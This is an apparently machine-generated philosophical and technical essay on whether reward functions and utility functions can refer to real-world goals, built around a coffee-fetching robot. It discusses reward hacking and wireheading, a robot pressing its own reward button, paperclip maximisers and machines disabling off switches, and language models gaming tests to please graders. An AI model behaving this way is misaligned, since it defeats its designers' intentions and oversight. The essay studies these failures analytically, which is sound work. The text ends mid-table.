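# How Formal Reward Functions and Value Models Refer to the World

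## What a formal objective contains and what it leaves out

A formal objective is a goal written in mathematics or computer code. Decision theorists use utility functions, and engineers use reward functions to train machines by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Both take a description of a situation and return a number, with higher numbers for better situations. Neither contains anything that ties the description to the situation. A program may have a variable named "coffee", but it would run the same way if the programmer had named the variable "x17". People who write objectives for machines therefore face a practical version of a question philosophers have long asked about words: how symbols come to stand for things in the world, whether they do so at all, and what it would take for them to misrepresent those things.

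### The parts of the mathematics

A utility function, $u$, assigns a real number to each possible outcome of a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Under this theory, a decision-maker should weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and choose the act with the highest total. If $u$ represents someone's preferences, then so does $2u + 5$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures with different numbers.

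Reinforcement learning deals with choices made over time, and its standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

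The reward function is a rule, whereas the reward signal is the number that the learner receives from some physical or software process. Murphy gives two accounts of where that number comes from. In his general picture of an agent, the agent computes the reward internally by comparing its own state with its goal. In his definition of an MDP, the environment sends out the reward. The difference has little effect on the equations, but it might matter a good deal in a physical machine.

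Most agents do not see the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which depends on the hidden state $s_t$ through a probability $p(o_t \mid s_t)$. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many different places. The agent therefore has to rely on its whole history of observations and actions, $h_t$, or on a belief state $p(s_t \mid h_t)$, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

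A world model, $p_\theta$, is the system's representation of its environment, which it uses to predict observations. Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term remains ambiguous and is applied to learned simulators, video generators and even action policies. Zhu's formulation covers many environments and tasks, with a reward function $r_g$ for each task $g$. Zhu assumes for simplicity that $r_g$ is given, but notes in a footnote that designing it is an important engineering problem.

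Where nobody can write the reward function down, engineers often train a network on human or machine judgments and use its output as the reward. Such a reward model, $r_\phi(x, y)$, takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score. In the commonest design, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores predicts which response a judge would prefer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\phi(x, y_1) - r_\phi(x, y_2))}}$$

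The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the output as a probability that the input is of high quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) more carefully describes the score as a learned preference signal that is not necessarily a calibrated probability that an answer is correct. The formula supports the second description because it uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction.

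### A robot that fetches coffee

Suppose an engineer builds a household robot whose objective is 1 if its owner has coffee and 0 otherwise. Let $C$ be the set of states in which the owner has coffee. Then $R(s) = 1$ if $s$ is in $C$, and $R(s) = 0$ otherwise. This function takes one line to write, but all the difficulty is in specifying what "the owner has coffee" means. The function contains only the set $C$, not the English phrase used to define it.

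The example comes from *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, a question that the user mlogan posted on the forum LessWrong. Writers on AI safety usually tell stories like this one to warn that a very capable machine could maximise the function by doing something terrible that the function failed to rule out. mlogan instead asked how anyone could give a machine this utility function in the first place. He considered five routes and found a fault in each.

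If the machine understands how matter behaves, the engineer could define having coffee in terms of the positions and properties of atoms. Some theorists take for granted that utility has this form. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against this view, which it calls "reductive utility" and describes as a function from physical configurations of the universe to real numbers. mlogan objects that nobody knows how to begin writing a definition that a competent engineer might trust. A crude one, such as a mixture of atoms with the composition of coffee close to the owner's body, is easy to produce but obviously bad. He compares the project to defining "cat" as a property of pixels. No one builds an image classifier that way, and anyone who could write such a definition would not need the classifier. This argument rests on what people now know how to do, so it does not show that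 no adequate definition exists.

The engineer might instead let the robot try things and have the owner report after each trial whether he has coffee. mlogan quickly sets this approach aside because he is asking about utility functions specified in advance, and here the engineer hasn't specified one.

mlogan argues that it is circular to rely on natural language instead of a formal utility function, even if the machine already understands English. If someone asked for coffee, the machine would have to turn the request into a formal utility function, and it would also need a motive to maximise that function. To supply the motive, the engineer would have to install another function, which is 1 if the machine formalises people's requests and maximises the results, and 0 otherwise. That function seems much harder to write than the one about coffee. One might question the argument's premise that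 a motive can enter a machine only as a utility function that somebody has already written.

In his view, giving the request to a machine that understands and manipulates formal systems works no better. This approach is circular in the same way and, more obviously, the engineer can't enter the request without already having a formal predicate for "I have coffee", which is what was missing in the first place.

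The last route is an existence proof. A person could decide to serve the coffee function slavishly, so such maximisers must be possible in nature, whether or not anyone can build one. mlogan replies that if this person first formalises "has coffee", he faces the original problem. If he relies instead on ordinary intuitions about what having coffee is, mlogan argues, he is not maximising a pre-specified formal function, so his example does not show that such a maximiser is possible. Still, people who rely on these intuitions do fetch coffee, and they generally notice when they have brought the wrong drink.

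mlogan grants that some utility function describes the preferences of any sufficiently coherent agent, but he doubts that an engineer can choose the function first and build the agent to match. If that is impossible, he argues, formal results about utility functions, such as those about machines that disable their own off switches, do not apply to real machines, and everything depends on what training happens to instil. Commenters on the page took the problem seriously. One commenter thought that most of the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) lies in giving a machine formal preferences that relate to the real world at all. Another suggestion was that writing a utility function might still make sense in special cases, for instance where some very simple function would secure most of what is valuable.

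### Why chess looks easy

mlogan exempts one class of objectives from his doubts. Writing a utility function is easy, he says, when it is about a formal system, and his examples are Go and databases; in the original post he also mentions chess and the search for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

The rules of chess define checkmate as a property of positions, and a program can store a position completely. If the stored position satisfies the definition, it is checkmate, and there is nothing beyond the position for the program to be wrong about. Wooden pieces on a board are just another way of recording the position. The coffee robot's stored state, however, is separate from the owner's mug, so it can contain a 1 while the mug is empty.

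One commenter countered that people specify goals for machines all the time, though the goals have meaning only for the people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, produces winning moves even though it seems unlikely to have any idea what Go is, and the commenter had written code that morning to insert a record into a database. mlogan agreed about these cases but denied that they helped with the coffee example.

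The exemption is probably narrower than it looks. Whether a table contains a certain row is a formal matter that can be checked in the database. But a company usually wants the row there because a customer has paid, and whether the customer has paid is not a formal matter, just as whether the owner has coffee is not. mlogan was uneasy about a related case involving chess, whose rules don't refer to matter or computers. He could imagine a superintelligence, instructed to be as good at chess as possible, turning all available matter into computers. He suspected that similar objections might apply to that story, but he hadn't thought them through.

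A goal can be hard to formalize even when the environment is software. Murphy discusses agents that play the video game Minecraft under English instructions such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". He points out that even with full access to the state of the game, it can be hard to tell from a single state or transition whether the agent has followed the instruction. The researchers behind MineDojo, a Minecraft simulator for training agents, therefore trained a model to score the most recent video frames against the instruction. In computer chess, the rules themselves define winning, so the designer can use that definition without having to translate an English instruction.

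### Content, intention and pursuit

Arguments about the coffee robot tend to run together three questions, and it helps to give each a name.

1. Content: does the specification have determinate content? An interpretation assigns things, properties or events in the world to the terms of a specification. The content is determinate when one interpretation is correct and its rivals are not.
2. Intention: is that content what the designer meant to ask for?
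3. Pursuit: does the trained system pursue it?

If $C$ could equally well stand for the owner's having coffee or for his having any brown liquid in a mug, and nothing settles which, the failure is one of content. If $C$ definitely stands for his having coffee, and the robot brings him the neighbour's coffee, the robot has fully met its objective and the failure is one of intention. Even if the engineer has written exactly the right objective, training may still produce a robot that carries cups to the table whether or not there is anything in them.

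The familiar warnings are about intention. Murphy repeats the story of an agent rewarded for making paper clips that converts the whole world into a paper clip factory, because the user forgot to specify constraints such as not killing people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the worry a mathematical form. A true reward function $r^*$ expresses the designer's preferences over a set of outcomes $\mathcal{O}$. Since $r^*$ is too complex to codify exactly, the agent optimises a proxy $\hat{r}$ over the same set. We can ask how far $\hat{r}$ departs from $r^*$ only if each member of $\mathcal{O}$ is the same outcome for both functions, so the model assumes the question of content is already settled. This assumption is reasonable, but results that depend on it cannot help with the coffee question.

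mlogan's own position combines doubts about content and pursuit. He holds that nobody knows how to specify even a very bad goal such as maximising paper clips, and that if somebody did, nobody would know how to install it. The second doubt has independent support in the way reinforcement learning works. A comment on the post *agi will have learnt utility functions* separates reward, a signal that updates the system's cognition, from goals, which are components of plans for bringing about future outcomes. A robot that received reward whenever its owner had coffee need not have acquired the goal that he have it.

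The question of content comes before the other two, because unless something determines what $C$ stands for, there is nothing for the designer's intention to match or for the robot to pursue.

### Precise without being answerable

A specification is answerable to the world when facts independent of it could show that one of its evaluations is mistaken. It is precise when it assigns exactly one number to every input, and it can be precise without being answerable. For example, a lookup table that assigns 1 to state 17 and 0 to every other state is completely precise, but no fact about coffee bears on it. Someone who objects that state 17 should get 0 has no fact to cite until the engineer adds that state 17 is the one in which the owner has coffee. The table might then be wrong, and looking at the owner's mug could help settle the question. But the engineer made that addition in English, without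 changing the table.

More elaborate formalisms do not change this. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) specifies tasks with reward machines, which are automata that take in the truth values of a list of propositions at each step and output a reward. One of its tasks gives a reward of 1 when the agent has reached a red triangle, a green object and a blue object that is not a triangle, in that order. The automaton specifies exactly what "not" and "in that order" require, but it cannot detect whether anything is red. A reward machine for the coffee robot would need two states and an edge between them labeled "owner has coffee", and whatever decides when that label is true, such as a camera or a person with a button, is outside the machine.

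Decision theorists accept a similar point about probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility notes that the formalism doesn't require anyone to read its probabilities as an agent's degrees of belief, since one could also read them as objective chances. Outcomes seem to be in the same position, because the theory needs a set of them but doesn't restrict what the set contains.

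*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that rewards such as "7" are syntax, like the words of a sentence before anyone has interpreted them. Their meaning lies in preferences over policies, so two reward functions mean the same thing when they rank policies in the same way. This explains how an engineer can add intermediate rewards of a suitable mathematical form without changing the goal. It also makes sense of a theorem that Abel and colleagues proved in 2021, that some divisions of policies into good and bad can't be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the most recent state. But a policy is a rule that takes states to actions, so if the states are bare labels, a preference between policies is a preference between patterns of labels and still doesn't refer to the mug. Arguably, because a robot's policy runs on real motors and a real camera, ranking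 policies already ranks things that happen. That may well give the objective some content. It is less clear that it makes the objective answerable, because a fact about coffee could not obviously show a ranking of behaviours to be false.

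## Whether a reward function can be wrong

Suppose the coffee robot's tray has a sensor that outputs 1 when the tray holds a full cup and 0 otherwise, and the engineer uses this output as the reward signal. A child fills a mug with sand, and the robot brings the mug to its owner. The sensor outputs 1, but the owner has no coffee. Something has gone wrong, and people who work on reinforcement learning would disagree about whether the reward is wrong. Some regard reward as the quantity the agent should maximise, some as evidence about another quantity that the agent can't observe, and some as a training signal that changes the learner without being about anything.

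Descriptions and instructions differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A receipt is a description, which should match the world, so it is wrong if it lists a latte when the customer had tea. An order is an instruction, and someone should make the world match it. If a customer orders a latte and the barista serves tea, the drink is wrong, and the barista should change it. The order can be foolish, or can fail to express what the customer wanted, but the barista's mistake doesn't make it false.

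### Reward as the quantity to maximise

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. It leaves open questions such as whose goals these are and where the number comes from. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

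They start with histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. A goal is a preference relation over probability distributions on histories, so it can rank a certain history against a coin flip between two others. The goal makes no reference to the environment, which only limits the histories that an agent can bring about. One policy counts as better than another if, from some point in time onward, it always produces the preferred distribution. The preference relation then has to satisfy five axioms:

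1. Completeness: for any two distributions $A$ and $B$, the relation either ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
2. Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
3. Independence: mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order.
4. Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
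5. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same transition $t$ (an observation and an action) in front of $A$ and $B$ multiplies the difference in value between them by $\gamma(t)$, a number from 0 to 1.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function $u$ whose expected value agrees with the preferences. This alone yields a reward of sorts. Each time the history $h$ grows by a transition $t$, the agent could receive the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. But whoever calculates that number has to remember the entire history. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. If and only if a goal satisfies all five, there is a reward $r(t)$ that depends on a single transition, with

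$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

These axioms rule out some preferences. Someone who cannot compare justice with mercy, even to value them equally, violates completeness. A goal such as serving as much coffee as possible while keeping the expected number of spills below a limit can violate independence and continuity.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment in which Alice has to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through a reward function. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each form, the paper proves that some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. An example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the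 state records only the agent's position.

A household example shows why. The owner has one drink in the morning and one in the afternoon. He wants coffee at one of these times and tea at the other, and he doesn't care which comes first. Let $m$ be the reward for the morning drink and $a$ the reward for the afternoon drink. The two acceptable schedules have a combined return of

$$[m(\text{coffee}) + \gamma a(\text{tea})] + [m(\text{tea}) + \gamma a(\text{coffee})]$$

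Rearranging the terms gives the combined return of the two unacceptable schedules, coffee twice and tea twice. So the engineer can't choose numbers that make both acceptable schedules beat both unacceptable ones. The owner's preference violates the fifth axiom. After a morning coffee he ranks tea above coffee, and after a morning tea he ranks coffee above tea, but multiplying a difference by a number from 0 to 1 can't reverse its sign. The engineer can solve the problem by adding the morning's drink to the state.

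Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that expressed them. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. Finally, they proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them, so Alice needs to know which environment Bob will be working in.

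In all of these cases, the reward function misstates a task that was defined some other way. Abel and colleagues treat reward as a way of expressing a task that Alice has already defined, and a reward function is mistaken when it ranks Bob's behaviour differently from how Alice does. If there is no Alice, and the reward function simply is the agent's aim, then there is no earlier task for it to misstate, so a robot whose aim is to collect 1s from its tray has done well with the sand.

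Bowling and colleagues draw a related distinction between subjective and objective goals. A goal is subjective if the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective if a designer supplies the reward based on observations that may include more than the agent's. If the sensor is the robot's only source of information about the mug, the histories with sand and with coffee are identical, so no preference over histories can favour one. The owner's observations include the taste, so a reward based on them would be 0 for the sand, and the engineer could fault the sensor for giving a different reward.

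On this reading, a reward function is an instruction, but checking whether the robot has complied requires a description. "Bring about a state in which the owner has coffee" is an instruction, and the sensor's output describes the result. In the case of the sand, the description is false, but the instruction still applies. Researchers study such gaps between the intended reward and the signal under the name of corrupted reward channels. If the engineer instead defines reward as whatever the sensor outputs, the output no longer describes anything and can't be false. The reward of 1 was then correct, though the engineer may regret the definition.

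### Reward as evidence

In a talk at UMass Amherst's *First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* on 1 May, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asked what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in people and other animals. His puzzle is that reward seems to have two jobs. Its functional job is to update the learner, as it does in temporal-difference learning. There the learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the future reward to expect from each state, and after moving from $s$ to $s'$ it corrects the estimate by

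$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

A mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese, with $r = 1$, comes to value the sound. For reward to teach values in this way, the signal has to be simple enough for an animal to have from birth. Reward also has a normative role, as what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

De Font-Reaulx argues that neither of the usual candidates for reward can do both jobs. Nativists identify reward with the innate signals that food, sex and injury trigger. That suits the functional job, but it makes science and love mere means of producing such signals, and it implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them directly (wireheading). Others identify reward with the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as seeing one's children flourish. But acquiring a goal is a kind of learning, and learning already requires something to optimise. Such goals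 also work very differently from innate signals such as the taste of sugar.

His answer, evidentialism, gives the two jobs to different things. Reward signals do the updating by providing evidence about "basic value", a hidden quantity that the mind represents and optimises. He compares this to vision, where an object produces a signal on the retina that updates a representation of the object's distance. That representation is about the distance, not the retina. Likewise, the signal from the cheese updates a representation that is about value, not the signal.

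In the formal model, a hidden parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s, a, s')$ of each transition. The agent never observes $\theta$. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on $\theta$, maintains a belief $b_t(\theta) = P(\theta \mid h_t)$ given its history, and estimates value by averaging over the possibilities. If the model is well specified and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, the belief concentrates on the true parameter $\theta^*$. The agent doesn't even have to be Bayesian. Ordinary temporal-difference learning converges to the right values, at least when the learner keeps a separate table entry for each state, provided that the signal $o_{t+1}$ is unbiased:

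$$E[o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Random noise in the signal therefore averages out and does no harm, but bias stays in the estimates. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal tracks sugar. In an invented case, a salad has a basic value of 1 and a doughnut 0.2, but their signals average 0.5 and 0.9. After a thousand meals, the agent's estimates will be close to 0.5 and 0.9, so it will rank the doughnut above the salad. Another thousand meals will make these estimates more stable without correcting them.

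Under evidentialism, a reward can be mistaken because it is a description, and the sensor's 1 is misleading evidence. The robot might be able to discount that evidence. In an online exchange about human values, Lorell describes someone who reacts badly to eating ant larvae and then learns that he has a hardwired aversion to ants in his mouth. Because the aversion partly explains the reaction, the reaction becomes weaker evidence that he doesn't value the dish, just as a wet sidewalk becomes weaker evidence of rain once you learn that the sprinklers were on. Similarly, a robot that learned that its sensor responds to anything heavy could discount the 1, but it would have to learn this from something other than the sensor. If the sensor is its only source of information, the robot is no better off than the agent whose only signal is sugar.

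One objection De Font-Reaulx considers is that a model that separates the signal from the target is no longer reinforcement learning. He replies that the standard model is the special case in which the two are the same number. This seems right, and it means we can't use the standard equations to decide which interpretation to adopt.

The other objection is that de Font-Reaulx is committed to value existing out in the world. He denies this, saying that basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We can explain Kurt's psychology completely even if nothing in the world is holy, and de Font-Reaulx regards it as a further question whether anything makes representations of value accurate. That reply works as psychology, but it creates a problem for the convergence result, which compares the agent's estimates with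 $\theta^*$. If nothing is holy, there may be no $\theta^*$ for Kurt's estimates to approach, and then no signal can mislead him about it. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx takes the stronger view that rational agents no more determine an option's value than they determine its weight. That would give Kurt's estimates a fact to approach, although many philosophers would dispute it.

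An engineer could avoid this dispute by stipulating that $\theta^*$ concerns the owner's coffee, but $\theta$ is also a symbol, and something has to connect it to the mug. Calling it "basic value" doesn't do that, just as naming a variable "coffee" doesn't.

At the same symposium, Sripada argued in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that experience cannot correct an agent's ultimate aims. He compared an agent's value estimates to beliefs in Bayesian learning, and its reward function to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy. Learning changes the value estimates but not the reward function. So although Bayesian learners who start with different beliefs converge given enough evidence, as long as none starts with a probability of 0 or 1, this doesn't show that agents' reward functions would converge. A higher-order reward function could select among lower ones,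 but learning would still leave the higher-order function unchanged.

De Font-Reaulx could accept much of this, since on his view basic value itself never changes. His view and evidentialism differ partly over whether "reward" names the fixed standard or the incoming signal. Evidentialism explains how a signal can be wrong about the standard, but not how the standard itself could be wrong. This limit matters in a case raised by a commenter on the post *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, in which a sadist enjoys hurting people but doesn't endorse it and avoids doing it. His pleasure can be misleading evidence about what he values only if something else settles what he values.

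In a forum comment, the user paul_dfr distinguished a constitutive reward signal, which is itself the thing to optimise, from an evidential one, which is evidence of what is valuable. The user suggested that an agent unsure of an evidential signal's accuracy would have reason to avoid irreversible actions, because later evidence might show that what it took to be valuable wasn't.

### A written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

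*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already applied a similar idea to reward functions that people write down. It proposed that a robot should treat the function it receives as evidence about the intended reward, not as its definition. The paper compares this to how people interpret speech. "Some of the apples are red" usually conveys that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, a robot can infer what a designer probably wanted from her choice of this function for the environment she had in mind.

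The derivation starts with the designer. She has a true reward with weights $w^*$, and she writes a proxy with weights $\tilde{w}$ for a training environment $\tilde{M}$. Each trajectory $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the time spent on grass, and its reward is the weighted sum $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces in $\tilde{M}$. A perfect designer would choose the proxy whose behaviour had the highest true reward, $w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}$. A fallible one is merely more likely to choose better proxies:

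$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w^*)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how good she is at the job, and $\tilde{Z}(w^*)$ adds up the numerator over all the proxies she could have written. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

Suppose there are only two candidates for the coffee robot's true reward. The first gives 1 for any full cup, and the second gives 1 for a cup of coffee and 0 for a cup of sand. The engineer could have written either, and wrote the first. Let $\beta = 2$, give the candidates equal prior probability, and assume that the robot brings the nearest cup that gets the full reward.

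In a test kitchen without sand, the robot brings coffee whichever function the engineer writes. Both functions therefore score 1 on both candidates. The probability of writing "any full cup" is $e^2/(e^2 + e^2) = 0.5$ under either function, so what she wrote is no evidence about sand.

Now suppose the test kitchen had a mug of sand that was closer than the coffee. The robot would have brought the sand if she wrote "any full cup" and the coffee if she wrote "coffee only". If she wanted any full cup, both results were equally good, and the probability of what she wrote is still 0.5. If she wanted coffee, what she wrote led to a score of 0 instead of a possible 1, and its probability is $e^0/(e^0 + e^2) \approx 0.12$. The posterior probability that she wanted any full cup is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.12) \approx 0.81$.

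| True reward | Posterior after a kitchen without sand | Posterior after a kitchen with sand |
|---|---|---|
| Any full cup | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Coffee only | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The same written reward function supports different conclusions depending on where its author tested it. If it was tested in the kitchen without sand and the robot later finds a mug of sand, the robot should value the sand at 0.5, the average under its two candidate reward functions, and value coffee at 1. It will go past the sand to get the coffee. A robot that takes the written function literally values both at 1 and picks up whichever is nearer.

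An engineer can also write a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats these as independent observations of one true reward, so their probabilities multiply. If the engineer wrote "any full cup" for two kitchens where sand was closer than the coffee, the probability that she meant it would rise to about 0.95.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer writes a proxy reward for a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then faces maps that are 5% lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's map, so the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start. Maximising expected reward would ignore this uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with the average weights, so the robot instead planned for the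 worst case among weights sampled from its posterior. It entered the lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally, even in a harder version where the designer had forgotten that lava might exist and the robot had 50 numerical features, none of which was a lava detector. When the proxy depended on the output of a terrain classifier, all the methods did worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

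The method has limits, most of which its inventors acknowledge. A cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Computing $\tilde{Z}$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so the inventors had to approximate it. The most important limit for the mug of sand is that the prior has to include a reward function close to the true one. If the tray sensor is the robot's only source of information about the cup, "any full cup" and "coffee only" are the same function of its features, so inference cannot distinguish them.

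Here a written reward is a description of an instruction, and it is wrong if it misdescribes what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes the designer as knowing the true reward implicitly. So whether the written function is mistaken depends on a fact about her. The contents of the mug matter because she cares about them, and if she wanted any full cup, the sand would be fine. The method doesn't allow the true reward itself to be wrong, and it assumes that the designer's wishes are definite enough to determine a particular $w^*$.

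### Reward as a training signal

One could argue that a reward function needs no interpretation, because it is just whatever code occupies a certain slot in a learning algorithm, and what happens when the algorithm runs is a question for computer science. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, developed a view of this kind under the slogan that reward is not the optimization target. The post *Two notions of a goal* summarises it as the claim that reward merely shapes an agent's dispositions.

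Turner's argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the network's weights $\psi$ change after an action $a$ by

$$\Delta\psi = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(a \mid s)$$

where $G$ is the return that followed and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The return is a multiplier. It determines how much more likely the action becomes, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent $G$ or to aim at it.

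Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The computations active at that moment are probably about trash and cans, so training strengthens those. Suppose the robot later learns that it could press the button itself. Pressing it would change the robot's future behaviour, but training has shaped the robot to put trash away, which gives it no obvious motive to press. It might even have a motive to leave the button alone, since a robot devoted to the button would stop collecting trash. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

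He also answers the argument that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who aim at it. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching red things. He argues that theorems guaranteeing convergence to the reward-maximising policy don't support the argument either, because they assume thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

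*Two notions of a goal* probably offers the best reply. It grants that agents typically don't pursue reward as such, but separates the states an agent pursues from its success metric, the magnitude it uses to represent how valuable states are. Eating an ice cream is a state to pursue, while reward belongs to the metric. An agent that keeps learning has to choose between using what it knows and trying something that might be better, and it needs a single quantity to compare them. Neuroscientists also have evidence that animals use a "common currency" of value to guide their behavior.

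This is a good argument about animals and about machines that keep learning after their release. It is weaker for a network whose weights no longer change, and the post acknowledges that virtually all models of its time had a training cutoff. The argument also shows only that the agent needs some quantity for comparing options, which need not be the reward signal. In a note, the post itself treats reward signals as evidence of the metric, which leads back to evidentialism.

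Turner's case is weaker for systems that plan. A program that searches possible futures for the one its reward function scores highest is literally optimising reward. Researchers also select algorithms that earn high reward. Participants in the discussion of *Reward is the optimization target* considered the effort that went into designing Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method, but one of them came to think that selection by people was probably too weak to produce policies that have reward as their goal.

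Language models pose a newer difficulty for Turner's original argument, which relied on thoughts about reward being rare early in training, leaving few for reward to strengthen. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, some of it about rewards and grading, before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had missed this, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts. He considers the question empirical. Evidence that a model games its tests won't settle it, because passing the tests, pleasing the grader and getting reward go together in training, and the model could be aiming at any of them. An experimenter would have to create situations where these goals conflict and see which one the model gives up.

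If reward is a training signal, the sensor's 1 for the mug of sand changes the robot only if it occurs during training. It then makes the robot slightly more likely to pick up the next heavy mug, and enough such mugs would produce a robot that treats sand and coffee alike. The reward is neither a description nor an instruction, so it can't be false, but it can reinforce the wrong behavior. The engineer, however, may be wrong to predict that rewarding full cups will produce a robot that fetches coffee.

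A reward can even be the right one to use because it differs from what the designer values. Abel and colleagues note that reward can define a task or serve as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Satinder Singh and others, in earlier work cited by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, observed that the best reward for an agent with limited abilities may differ from the designer's measure of success. The engineer might give the robot 0.1 for reaching the kitchen, although the owner gains nothing from its being there. That number would be wrong as a description of what the owner values, but it might be how the robot learns to bring him coffee.

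## Whether a formula can fix what its own terms refer to

An argument in the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *Realism and Reason* (1977) implies that an engineer can never fix what "coffee" stands for just by writing more sentences about it. She can add that coffee is a drink, that people make it from roasted beans, and that sand isn't coffee. But if an interpretation only has to make the right sentences true, other interpretations will always do so equally well, and under some of them "coffee" will stand for something else.

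Putnam's original argument uses theorems from mathematical logic. There is an easier version, which PhilPapers, in *The model theoretic argument*, describes as a permutation of the objects in the world. It goes like this:

1. A sentence is true or false under an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate.
2. If we shuffle the objects and reassign every term to match, every sentence keeps its truth value.
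3. Only the truth values of sentences can make one interpretation correct and another incorrect.
4. Therefore the original interpretation is no more correct than the shuffled one, and the terms have no determinate reference.

### Four objects and a shuffle

Suppose the robot's world contains only the owner, the robot, a mug of coffee and a mug of sand. The engineer's language has the predicates Owner, Robot, Coffee and Sand, each true of one object, and a relation, Has. Her objective gives each outcome $w$ the utility

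$$U(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \exists x\, \exists y\, (\text{Owner}(x) \wedge \text{Coffee}(y) \wedge \text{Has}(x, y)) \text{ is true in } w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In English, the utility is 1 if an owner has some coffee.

Now let a permutation $\pi$ swap the owner with the robot and the coffee with the sand. "Owner" becomes true of the robot, and "Coffee" becomes true of the mug of sand. The relation has to change in the same way, so for any objects $a$ and $b$,

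$$\text{Has}^*(\pi(a), \pi(b)) \text{ in } w \iff \text{Has}(a, b) \text{ in } w$$

If the owner has the coffee, the new relation holds between the robot and the sand, even if the robot is nowhere near the sand.

| Outcome | "Has" is true of, originally | "Has" is true of, after the shuffle | Utility under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has the coffee | owner, coffee | robot, sand | 1 |
| The owner has the sand | owner, sand | robot, coffee | 0 |
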